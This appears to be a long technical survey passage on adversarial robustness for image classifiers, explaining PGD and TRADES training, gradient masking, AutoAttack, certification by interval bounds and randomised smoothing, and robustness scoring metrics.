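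Another problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, which doesn't imply that it falls in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both initially zero, and two perturbations tie for worst, with losses 1 + 3u + v and 1 − u + v. The gradient for the first is (3, 1), and a step of 0.1 against it gives u = −0.3 and v = −0.1. The first loss falls from 1 to 0, but the second rises to 1.2, so the worst-case loss increases from 1 to 1.2. Lowering v alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

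When Mądry and colleagues trained their networks, the loss on perturbed training examples fell steadily. According to the tutorial, training follows the theorem's prediction more closely as the search for the perturbation δ improves.

### What the search finds

Mądry and colleagues examined the inner problem by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the final losses for a given image were close together, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

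Madry et al. conjectured that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and that a network robust to PGD should also resist other such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated perturbations with a much higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely reach. If many distinct perturbations are almost equally bad, this also complicates the use of Danskin's theorem, because a training step that reduces the loss at one may raise it at another. Starting PGD from a new random point on each pass probably helps, because the network then trains on different perturbations.

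The two main networks had these settings and results:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| PGD steps in training | 40 of size 0.01 | 7 of size 2/255 |
| Strongest PGD test | 100 steps, 20 restarts | 20 steps |
| Accuracy under that test | 89.3% | 45.8% |

On MNIST, the network's accuracy was 93.2% against a single 40-step search, the same kind used in training. Taking the worst result from 20 such searches reduced accuracy to 90.4%, and lengthening them to 100 steps reduced it to 89.3%. So even when restarts end at similar losses, only some cross the decision boundary.

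The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer had 32 filters, but adversarial training had left only three in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters compares one pixel with a threshold and outputs zero if the pixel is darker. An ℓ∞ opponent that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 therefore cannot affect the output for a pixel more than 0.3 below the threshold. The filters suit digits that are nearly black and white and a limit on how much each pixel can change. When Mądry and colleagues built such filters into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled them on every test image.

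Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their CIFAR-10 result was far from satisfactory. They expected larger networks to do better, because they had found that small ones could fail to learn anything useful when trained against PGD.

### Why one-step training fails

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a search that needs less computation. It takes a single ℓ∞ step of size ε from the unaltered input. If the loss were linear across the whole set, this step would reach the exact worst case. At small radii it often comes close, so training on FGSM perturbations is reasonable. At larger radii the loss is no longer close to linear, and the gradient at the centre is a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the set.

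Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture in three ways and tested each version at radius 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which is a warning sign of label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute each perturbation and produces only a narrow range of perturbations, so a network can learn to recognise them and infer the label. This network had learned to handle FGSM's perturbations but had no protection from the others in the allowed set.

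This network is also an example of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients weaken gradient-based attacks and make a model look more robust than it is. The gradient may be close to zero or point away from damaging perturbations nearby. PGD revealed the problem here because it recomputes the gradient after each step, but gradient masking can weaken PGD on other models too.

One check is to compare white-box attacks, which use the model's own gradients, with black-box attacks, which don't. An attacker who knows the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so if a black-box attack does more damage, the white-box search has missed a stronger attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, includes this comparison in its initial screening of models, with a discrepancy threshold of 0.15. The PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues pass this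 check, because attacks computed on a separately trained copy did less damage than attacks computed on the networks themselves.

### TRADES: a separate price for robustness

Standard adversarial training uses one loss for two aims, correct answers and stable answers. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates them. A model's errors under attack are of two kinds. Some inputs it gets wrong without any attack, and others it gets right but so close to the decision boundary that an allowed perturbation changes the answer. TRADES gives each kind its own term:

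$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second list departs from the first. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalises changes in the output under perturbation. PGD still searches for the worst perturbation, which is now the one that changes the network's output most.

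Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. With the usual logarithmic loss, standard adversarial training uses only the 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.51. The TRADES loss is 0.11 for the unaltered image plus β times 0.23 for the difference between the two predictions, which comes to 0.33 at β = 1 and 1.24 at β = 5. Only the first term uses the correct label, so a wrong prediction that stays the same under every perturbation adds nothing to the second.

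Raising β makes a network more stable but less accurate on unaltered inputs, so a comparison at a single value cannot establish whether TRADES or PGD training is better. In *MeanSparse*, for example, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) trained a small CIFAR-10 network both ways. PGD training reached 84.6% on unaltered images and 49.1% under attack, while TRADES, with a reported β of only 0.6, reached 83.0% and 47.0%. Bartoldson and colleagues used a β of 5 for a network that set a record in 2024.

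### Opponents that move the whole distribution

All these methods limit the perturbation of each example separately. Sinha and colleagues instead let the opponent replace the data distribution with any other within a set Wasserstein distance of it. This distance is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving its points. The modeller chooses the cost c(z, z₀) of moving an example from z₀ to z, usually a squared norm, and this cost has the same role as the norm in ordinary adversarial training. The modeller can forbid changes to labels, or to pixels outside a small patch, by giving them infinite cost.

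Because the limit applies to the average, the opponent can concentrate the movement on a few examples. With 100 examples and an average squared ℓ2 movement of at most 0.25, it can move every example by 0.5, as an ordinary ℓ2 ball of that radius allows, or move one vulnerable example by 5 and leave the other 99 unchanged. The shared allowance behind the support vector machine's penalty works similarly.

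A fixed limit is hard to handle for deep networks, so Sinha and colleagues charge the opponent a price γ per unit of cost instead. The problem then separates into one search per example:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big]$$

Here ℓ(θ; z) is the loss at the moved example. The search needs no projection because the penalty keeps the example close to its original position. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the expression inside the braces has a single peak, and gradient ascent converges to it. A single peak also rules out ties between maximisers, which cause trouble for Danskin's theorem.

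As a one-dimensional example, let the loss be z²/2 and the penalty for moving an example from z₀ = 1 to z be γ(z − z₀)²/2. For γ above 1, the opponent's best choice is z = γ/(γ − 1), so it moves the example to 2 when γ = 2 but only to 1.1 when γ = 11. At γ = 1 or below, the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty, so there is no best choice. γ must therefore exceed the curvature of the loss, which is 1 here, and larger values of γ weaken the opponent.

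The method needs smooth units in place of ReLUs, and it takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Sinha and colleagues claim only small to moderate amounts of robustness for it. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that the condition on γ is rarely practical. Bounding a network's curvature is very hard, and a γ large enough to be sure of meeting the condition keeps the perturbed examples so close to the originals that the method becomes ordinary training. At useful values of γ, the search for the worst perturbation again has many local maxima.

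They propose to improve the search in that harder setting by using a property of the best attack, which is that swapping destinations between examples can't lower its total cost. Separate searches for each example often produce attacks without this property. For instance, example A may end up near where B started, and B near where A started, so swapping their destinations would lower the total cost without changing the resulting distribution. One of their two methods runs the searches in parallel and reassigns the destinations. The other trains a second network whose form rules out such avoidable costs. In tests on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, the second method gave the strongest robustness overall.

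### What an approximate maximum guarantees

The guarantee behind the min-max objective requires the exact inner maximum, but a search gives only a lower bound on it. Training lowers this bound but may not lower the true worst-case loss, which did not fall for the FGSM-trained network.

Errors in the search for worst-case perturbations can carry over to the trained model. For a loss that is convex in the weights, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues bound the gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the best possible one by a sum of two terms. The first shrinks as training goes on. The second is the average amount by which the searches fell short of the true maximum, and further training doesn't remove it. They expect a similar result near a local optimum for neural networks, whose loss isn't convex in the weights.

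The theorem of Sinha and colleagues does not require convexity, but it does require a smooth loss and a high penalty γ on perturbations. Under those conditions, training approaches a point where the gradient of the worst-case objective is small. An error of e in the search for the worst-case perturbation adds a fixed amount proportional to e/(γ − L) to the theorem's error bound, where L is the largest curvature of the loss in the input. As γ falls towards L, the adversary gets stronger and the same search error adds more to the bound.

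Neither theorem covers PGD training of an ordinary ReLU network. Evidence that such a network is robust comes from attacking it after training, or from a certificate where one is available.

### Recent methods and the current record

Most recent work extends PGD training and keeps the min-max objective. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, treat the weights as random variables and penalise correlations between them, because their bound on robust test error depends on those correlations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents an add-on that improved robustness with three training methods but modestly reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

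In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack on unseen images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then falls as training continues. The usual remedy is to keep the version of the network that performed best during training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a training method called BETA avoids this decline, so the last version does about as well as the best.

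RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four white-box and black-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the highest scores as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Images | Perturbation set | Under AutoAttack | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
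| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% |

All four records date from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer model on the leaderboard. The first row uses the same perturbation set as the 45.8% result from 2017, though AutoAttack is a stronger test than the one used then. Accuracy on unaltered images has also risen, from 87.3% to 93.6%, but the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%.

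The record for accuracy under ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 came in two stages. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a very large network with TRADES and ten PGD steps, mostly on synthetic images from a generative model, and reached 73.71%. Amini and colleagues then added MeanSparse, which changes the trained network without retraining it. It replaces each internal signal that is close to its average with that average, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. This raised accuracy under attack to 75.28% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.05 points.

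MeanSparse masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, because a signal held at its average has a gradient of zero. They therefore ran two checks on a small network. Under a black-box attack, the network's accuracy was 60.3% with MeanSparse and 57.4% without it. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced the accuracy gain from 2.3 points to 2.0. These results suggest that most of the improvement on the small network is real. The gain on the record network was only 1.57 points, so a modest amount of masking would account for a larger share of it.

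Part of the remaining gap to 100% comes from the perturbation set. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and the language model GPT-4 examine the 2,629 attacked images that their network got wrong. These reviewers judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and some looked like a different one. Excluding those 727 images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The assumption that a perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged therefore fails for about 7% of the test images at a radius of 8/255.

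## How robustness is scored and certified

Each record on the *RobustBench* leaderboard gives one network's accuracy in one norm at one radius. Different scores can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

### The main scores

For a test input x, let d(x) be the size, in a chosen norm, of the smallest perturbation that makes the model give a wrong answer. If the model is already wrong, d(x) is zero. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of the N test inputs for which d(x) exceeds ε:

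$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x:\ d(x)>\varepsilon\}$$

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls the graph of ρ the robustness–perturbation curve. The curve starts at the accuracy on unaltered inputs and never rises as ε grows. The median smallest perturbation is the radius at which the curve crosses 50%, and the area under the curve is the average of d(x).

When a model is tested against several perturbation types, average accuracy is the mean of its robust accuracies for each type, and union accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every type. Suppose a model gets 7 of 10 images right under ℓ∞ attack and 6 of 10 under ℓ2 attack. Its average accuracy is 65%. Its union accuracy is 60% if every image that fails under ℓ∞ also fails under ℓ2, but only 30% if no image fails under both. Union accuracy therefore can't be calculated from the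 published accuracies for each norm without the results for each image.

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

### Curves that cross

Suppose we test two models on the same ten images. The smallest perturbations that make model A misclassify the images have sizes 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. For model B, the sizes are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8.

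| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90% | 80% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 90% | 60% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 0.8 | 20% | 60% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 1.1 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Median smallest perturbation | 0.7 | 1.0 | B |
| Area under the curve | 0.66 | 0.86 | B |

A benchmark with a radius of 0.5 would put A thirty points ahead, although a typical image takes a larger perturbation to fool B.

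The ranking of real networks also depends on the perturbation radius. Scionis and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on each of 20 networks. At the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a network trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 70.3% accuracy, and one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together kept 58.9%. At larger radii, the network trained against all three was more accurate. When they varied the ℓ2 radius, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

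One proposed score does not require choosing a single radius. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the pool's best network on each image. The network trained against three norms scores slightly higher on this measure, at 60.4% to 59.5%. But the area counts every radius up to the largest at which any network in the pool is robust on any image, including radii that may matter little to a particular user. The score also changes if someone adds a better network to the pool.

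### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack shows only that d(x) is no larger than the perturbation it found, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same set found a perturbation that the network classified as a two.

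Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify PGD's fixed step size as one of two common causes of such misses. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the radius. When progress stalls, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.

The second cause is the loss. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Raw scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.87. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but makes that probability round to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual logarithmic loss then rounds to zero. PGD has no direction to follow, so the network appears robust. Croce and Hein replace this loss with

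$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the correct class's raw score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, along with Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For all but two of more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

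FAB estimates d(x) directly. At each step it replaces the network with a linear approximation and uses the dual norm to compute the distance to that approximation's decision boundary. It then moves to this boundary while staying close to the original image. Whenever it reaches a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. One run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every radius, whereas PGD needs a new run for each.

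Scionis and colleagues combine several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. They divide a fixed number of passes through the network among the attacks, always giving more to the attack that improves the estimate most per pass. The largest gain over AutoAttack came in ℓ2, where one ImageNet network at radius 3 kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new ensemble. In ℓ∞ at the standard radius, AutoAttack remained stronger by an average of 0.2 points over 13 networks not used to design the ensemble. The ensemble also relies entirely on gradients, so all of its attacks could fail at once on a network that masks its gradients. AutoAttack's gradient-free component gives some protection against this.

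If an attack that takes little compute already puts a new defence's robustness score below the score of an older defence under a thorough attack, further tests of the new defence can't raise its score above the older one's.

### What a fixed-norm leaderboard leaves out

RobustBench ranks defences separately in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, so its figures can improve on AutoAttack's, but a model's entry still describes one norm and radius. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same networks in three norms, with radii of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show how much one column can conceal:

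| Network trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% | 50.1% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 45.2% | 35.5% |

The lowest figure in each row is an upper limit on union accuracy. The network trained against all three norms ranks last by average accuracy, but the ℓ∞ network ranks last by a wide margin when networks are scored by their lowest accuracy. These networks come from different papers and differ in more than their training norm, so the table compares scoring methods, not training methods.

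Norms cover only some of the changes that leave an image recognisable. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types. Three were norm-bounded attacks in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The other six shifted colours, moved pixels slightly, warped the image elastically, altered its JPEG encoding (two types), or kept changes within a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. Each attack type ran at 20 strengths, giving 180 attacks per model.

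Accuracy under a weak attack isn't comparable with accuracy under a strong one, so Dai and colleagues divide a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a small network trained against exactly that attack, and multiply by 100. A model with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the small network reaches 60%. The highest average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76. A model's worst-case score is its lowest score under any of the attacks, and the highest of these was 3.30.

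The score of 3.30 is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, so the model's own accuracy is lower still. If the specialist reached 60%, the model's accuracy would be about 2%. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so even the best model did worse than guessing against at least one attack. The score is also more lenient than union accuracy, because it uses the single worst attack for the whole test set, while union accuracy lets the attacker choose a different attack for each image.

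Different models had the best average and worst-case scores. The model with the best average was trained against three norms with extra data and was 88.9% accurate on unaltered images. A model trained only against ℓ2 was close behind, with an average of 65.44. The model with the best worst-case score was trained against LPIPS perturbations and was only 72.5% accurate on unaltered images. Elastic warping was among the hardest attacks, and no model averaged more than 38.48 against it. When Dai and colleagues trained a network against LPIPS perturbations for longer, its average score rose, but its worst-case score fell because of elastic warping.

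A worst-case score over many attacks depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes and how strong they are, since one attack can determine the result. The 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues covers more models (30) and adds ℓ0, but it leaves out colour changes and warping and doesn't update the 2023 worst-case result.

### Interval bounds for ℓ∞

A certificate has to cover every perturbation in the set at once. Interval bound propagation does this for ℓ∞ by tracking the range of values that each unit in the network can take:

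1. Each input entry lies within ε of its recorded value. Store the centre μ and half-width r of each range, so that r = ε at the start.
2. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns the centres into Wμ + b and the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is the ℓ∞ worst case for a linear function, applied to each unit.
3. A ReLU unit never decreases as its input grows, so apply it to both ends of each range.
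4. At the output, compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class still wins, the certificate holds.

Suppose a network has inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, each of which can change by up to ε = 0.1. Its two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Before the ReLU, their intervals have centres 0.2 and 1.0 and half-widths of 0.2, so the units range from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.8 to 1.2. The network's answer is correct if the second unit minus the first exceeds some threshold. The interval method puts the lowest possible difference at 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. But x₁ can't fall below x₂ here, so the difference is always 2x₂, which is at least 0.6. The method can therefore certify the input at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5, although the network is robust at both. It fails at 0.5 because it treats the two units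 as if they could reach their extremes independently.

This slack accumulates from layer to layer, and on an ordinary network it soon makes the bounds useless. Gowal and colleagues therefore include the bounds in the training loss and raise ε slowly from zero, which produces weights for which the bounds are tight. The bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes. After this training, an exact solver verified robustness at ε = 8/255 for 32.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 21.8% for the previous best method.

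Progress since then has been slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 35.8% at the same radius, the best result for a ReLU network among the methods it compares. An architecture designed to limit how fast its outputs can change reaches 40.4%. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack is much higher, at 75.28%.

Two networks in their paper show where some of this gap comes from. One, trained with PGD, kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Melis and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the first while keeping its interval bounds tight. It kept 36.7% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 35.8%. The second network's true robust accuracy is therefore known to within a percentage point, while the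 first's could be well below 42%. However, the second network was less accurate on unaltered images, at 53.7% compared with 73.6% for the first.

### Randomised smoothing for ℓ2

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's structure. Given any classifier f, it builds a classifier g that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input and returns the class that f chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the exact ℓ2 radius within which g's prediction can't change.

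The argument is simplest with two classes. Suppose f returns class A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. If an opponent moves the input by δ, every noisy copy moves by δ too. The prediction stays A as long as f still returns A for more than half of the copies.

Nothing is known about f except p, so the proof has to assume the least favourable f. It is the one whose class A region loses the most probability when the cloud moves. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the noise along δ then matters, and it follows a one-dimensional normal distribution. Let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and after the move the share of copies in class A is

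$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This exceeds one half exactly when the ℓ2 norm of δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With more than two classes, the radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where p_A is a lower bound on the top class's probability and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. With two classes and σ = 0.5, agreement among 90% of the noisy copies gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

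For a neural network, the probabilities are estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, and the number of samples limits the radius. With 200 samples, the radius can't exceed 1.83σ at 99.9% confidence, because even if the network assigns all 200 noisy copies of the input to the same class, the lower limit on p is 0.966. If the votes are too evenly divided, the classifier abstains.

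More noise allows certification at larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, using a smoothed classifier that was 67% accurate on unaltered images. At radius 3, their best classifier used σ = 1. It certified 12% of images and was 44% accurate on unaltered ones.

### The cost of changing norms

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to size R/√d, where d is the number of input entries, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size r can have an ℓ2 length of r√d. Cohen and colleagues also prove that R can't be increased without knowing more about the classifier, since for any perturbation longer than R, some f with the same class probabilities would give a different answer.

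| Input | Entries | ℓ∞ radius covered by R = 0.5 | R needed for the usual ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 1.74, for 8/255 |
| ImageNet image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 6.09, for 4/255 |

Stored images usually have 256 brightness levels, so a limit of 0.33/255 allows no change. The 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet is therefore almost no evidence of robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and even the radius of 3 covers only ℓ∞ changes of less than 2/255.

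Higher resolution partly compensates, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. An image with twice the width and height therefore stays recognisable at about twice the σ. The certified radius can then double, which cancels the doubling of √d. This helps when the extra pixels only show the same scene in finer detail, but it doesn't remove the gap at a given resolution.

The same mismatch occurs in network intrusion detection, with far fewer dimensions. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that label descriptions of network traffic as attacks or harmless. The assumed attacker can change each of 14 to 27 features, such as packet sizes and port numbers, by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an ℓ∞ limit, but smoothing gives an ℓ2 certificate. With 14 features, the certificate needs a radius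 of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, to cover the attacker. An ℓ2 radius of 0.05 has the same number as the attacker's limit but would cover changes of only 0.013 per feature if all 14 changed equally.

Conversion is practical because there are so few features. Li reports 55–100% certified accuracy at the converted radius on two of three data sets. Larger attacks are harder to certify against. Changes of 0.15 per feature require a radius of at least 0.56, but with σ = 0.25 and the 200 noisy copies Li draws per input, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.46. Li warns against reading the result as a full ℓ∞ certificate.

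Another problem is that some features are on–off flags in a packet's header, which an attacker can switch. Switching one is a change of 1 on Li's scale, well outside a limit of 0.05 in any norm.

### Valid certificates on wrong answers

A certificate covers only the neighbourhood of the input that the classifier receives, so the label may still be wrong and the input may already have been altered. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploit this in *Breaking certified defenses*. Their Shadow Attack sets no norm limit and searches for a perturbation that is smooth, changes the average colour little and affects the red, green and blue channels alike. The perturbation can look like a faint shadow on the picture even when its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm is much larger than the certified radius.

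The attack on a smoothed classifier alters an image to lower the loss for a wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies, so that the classifier assigns nearly all of the copies to that class. On CIFAR-10, the altered images received larger certified radii than the originals at all four noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for originals. On ImageNet, the radii were about equal at the lowest noise level and smaller for altered images at the two higher ones (0.38 against 0.61 at σ = 0.5).

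Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks certified with interval bounds. For nine small CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, an average of 33% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate, while only 28% of unaltered images received the right label with a certificate.

Each of these certificates is correct, because no image within the certified radius of the altered image has a different label. The original image lies outside that radius. Certified accuracy is unaffected, since it counts only correct labels on unaltered test images, but a certificate on an incoming image is not a sign that the image is genuine. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point and shows that certificates can help an attacker, because they reveal a distance within which the attacker need not search. An attack that used this information produced the smallest perturbations 74% more often than comparable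 attacks did.

### Worst case, regret and percentiles

Decision analysts also have to score robustness when they compare plans under many possible futures. Under the worst-case criterion, they choose the plan whose lowest performance is highest. Under the minimax regret criterion, they choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a plan's performance in a given future and the best performance of any plan in that future. Under a percentile criterion, they rank plans by a chosen percentile of their results, such as the median, regardless of how bad the worse results are.

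Suppose three models face five perturbation types, one of which is hard for all of them:

| Model | Accuracy, hard type | Accuracy, each other type | Worst case | Largest regret | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 35% | 40% | **35%** | 30 points | 40% |
| Q | 30% | 55% | 30% | **15 points** | 55% |
| R | 10% | 70% | 10% | 25 points | **70%** |

Each criterion selects a different model. The worst case depends only on the hard type, where P scores five points higher than Q. Regret also reflects P's 30-point shortfall on each of the other four types. The median is unaffected by R's failure on the hard type.

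McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, trace such disagreements to choices made in designing each metric. A metric may use absolute performance or regret, count all scenarios or only the bad ones, and reward high performance or low variation. Metrics based on similar choices tend to rank the options similarly. The case studies include Adelaide's water supply and the operation of a lake in Italy.

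Scores for classifiers involve the same choices. Like regret, MultiRobustBench compares each model with the best result available for the same attack, but it uses a ratio rather than a difference. The median smallest perturbation is a percentile over test inputs. The adversarial training objective takes the worst case over perturbations of each input, then averages over inputs.

If an opponent can choose the perturbation type, the worst case is the right criterion, and model R would be a poor choice. If the types arise by chance, an average or a percentile may describe performance better, but both require some idea of how often each type occurs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) makes the same distinction between robust optimisation and stochastic optimisation, which needs at least partial knowledge of the probabilities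 and is generally less conservative. Regret requires no probabilities, but it depends on which other models are in the comparison. Without model R, for instance, P's largest regret would fall from 30 points to 15 and Q's from 15 to 5.

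## Robust models that failed under a different kind of perturbation

A robust model is protected against the changes in its uncertainty set, and several well-known failures came from changes that the designers had left out of that set. The size of these failures often depends on how researchers measure the change, so most led to disputes.

### Robust controllers with fragile coefficients

The problem appeared in control engineering before machine learning. A controller steers a machine, called the plant, by measuring the plant's output and computing a correction. The engineer's model of the plant is never exact, so a robust controller keeps the system stable for every plant in an uncertainty set. The usual design methods did not allow for small errors in the controller's own coefficients, which can come from rounding or adjustment on site, for example.

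In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) gave examples in which four families of methods (H2, H∞, ℓ1 and μ) produced controllers so fragile that vanishingly small errors in their coefficients made the whole system unstable. One controller was designed to tolerate the largest possible increase in gain, the factor by which the control loop amplifies a signal. The gain can rise to 3.5 times its intended value, but a fall of just 0.08% makes the system unstable.

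In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä objected that the problem was already well known, that it came from poorly chosen examples, and that engineers could remove it by changing either the optimisation criterion or the way they implemented the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya replied in the same paper, disagreeing on every point.

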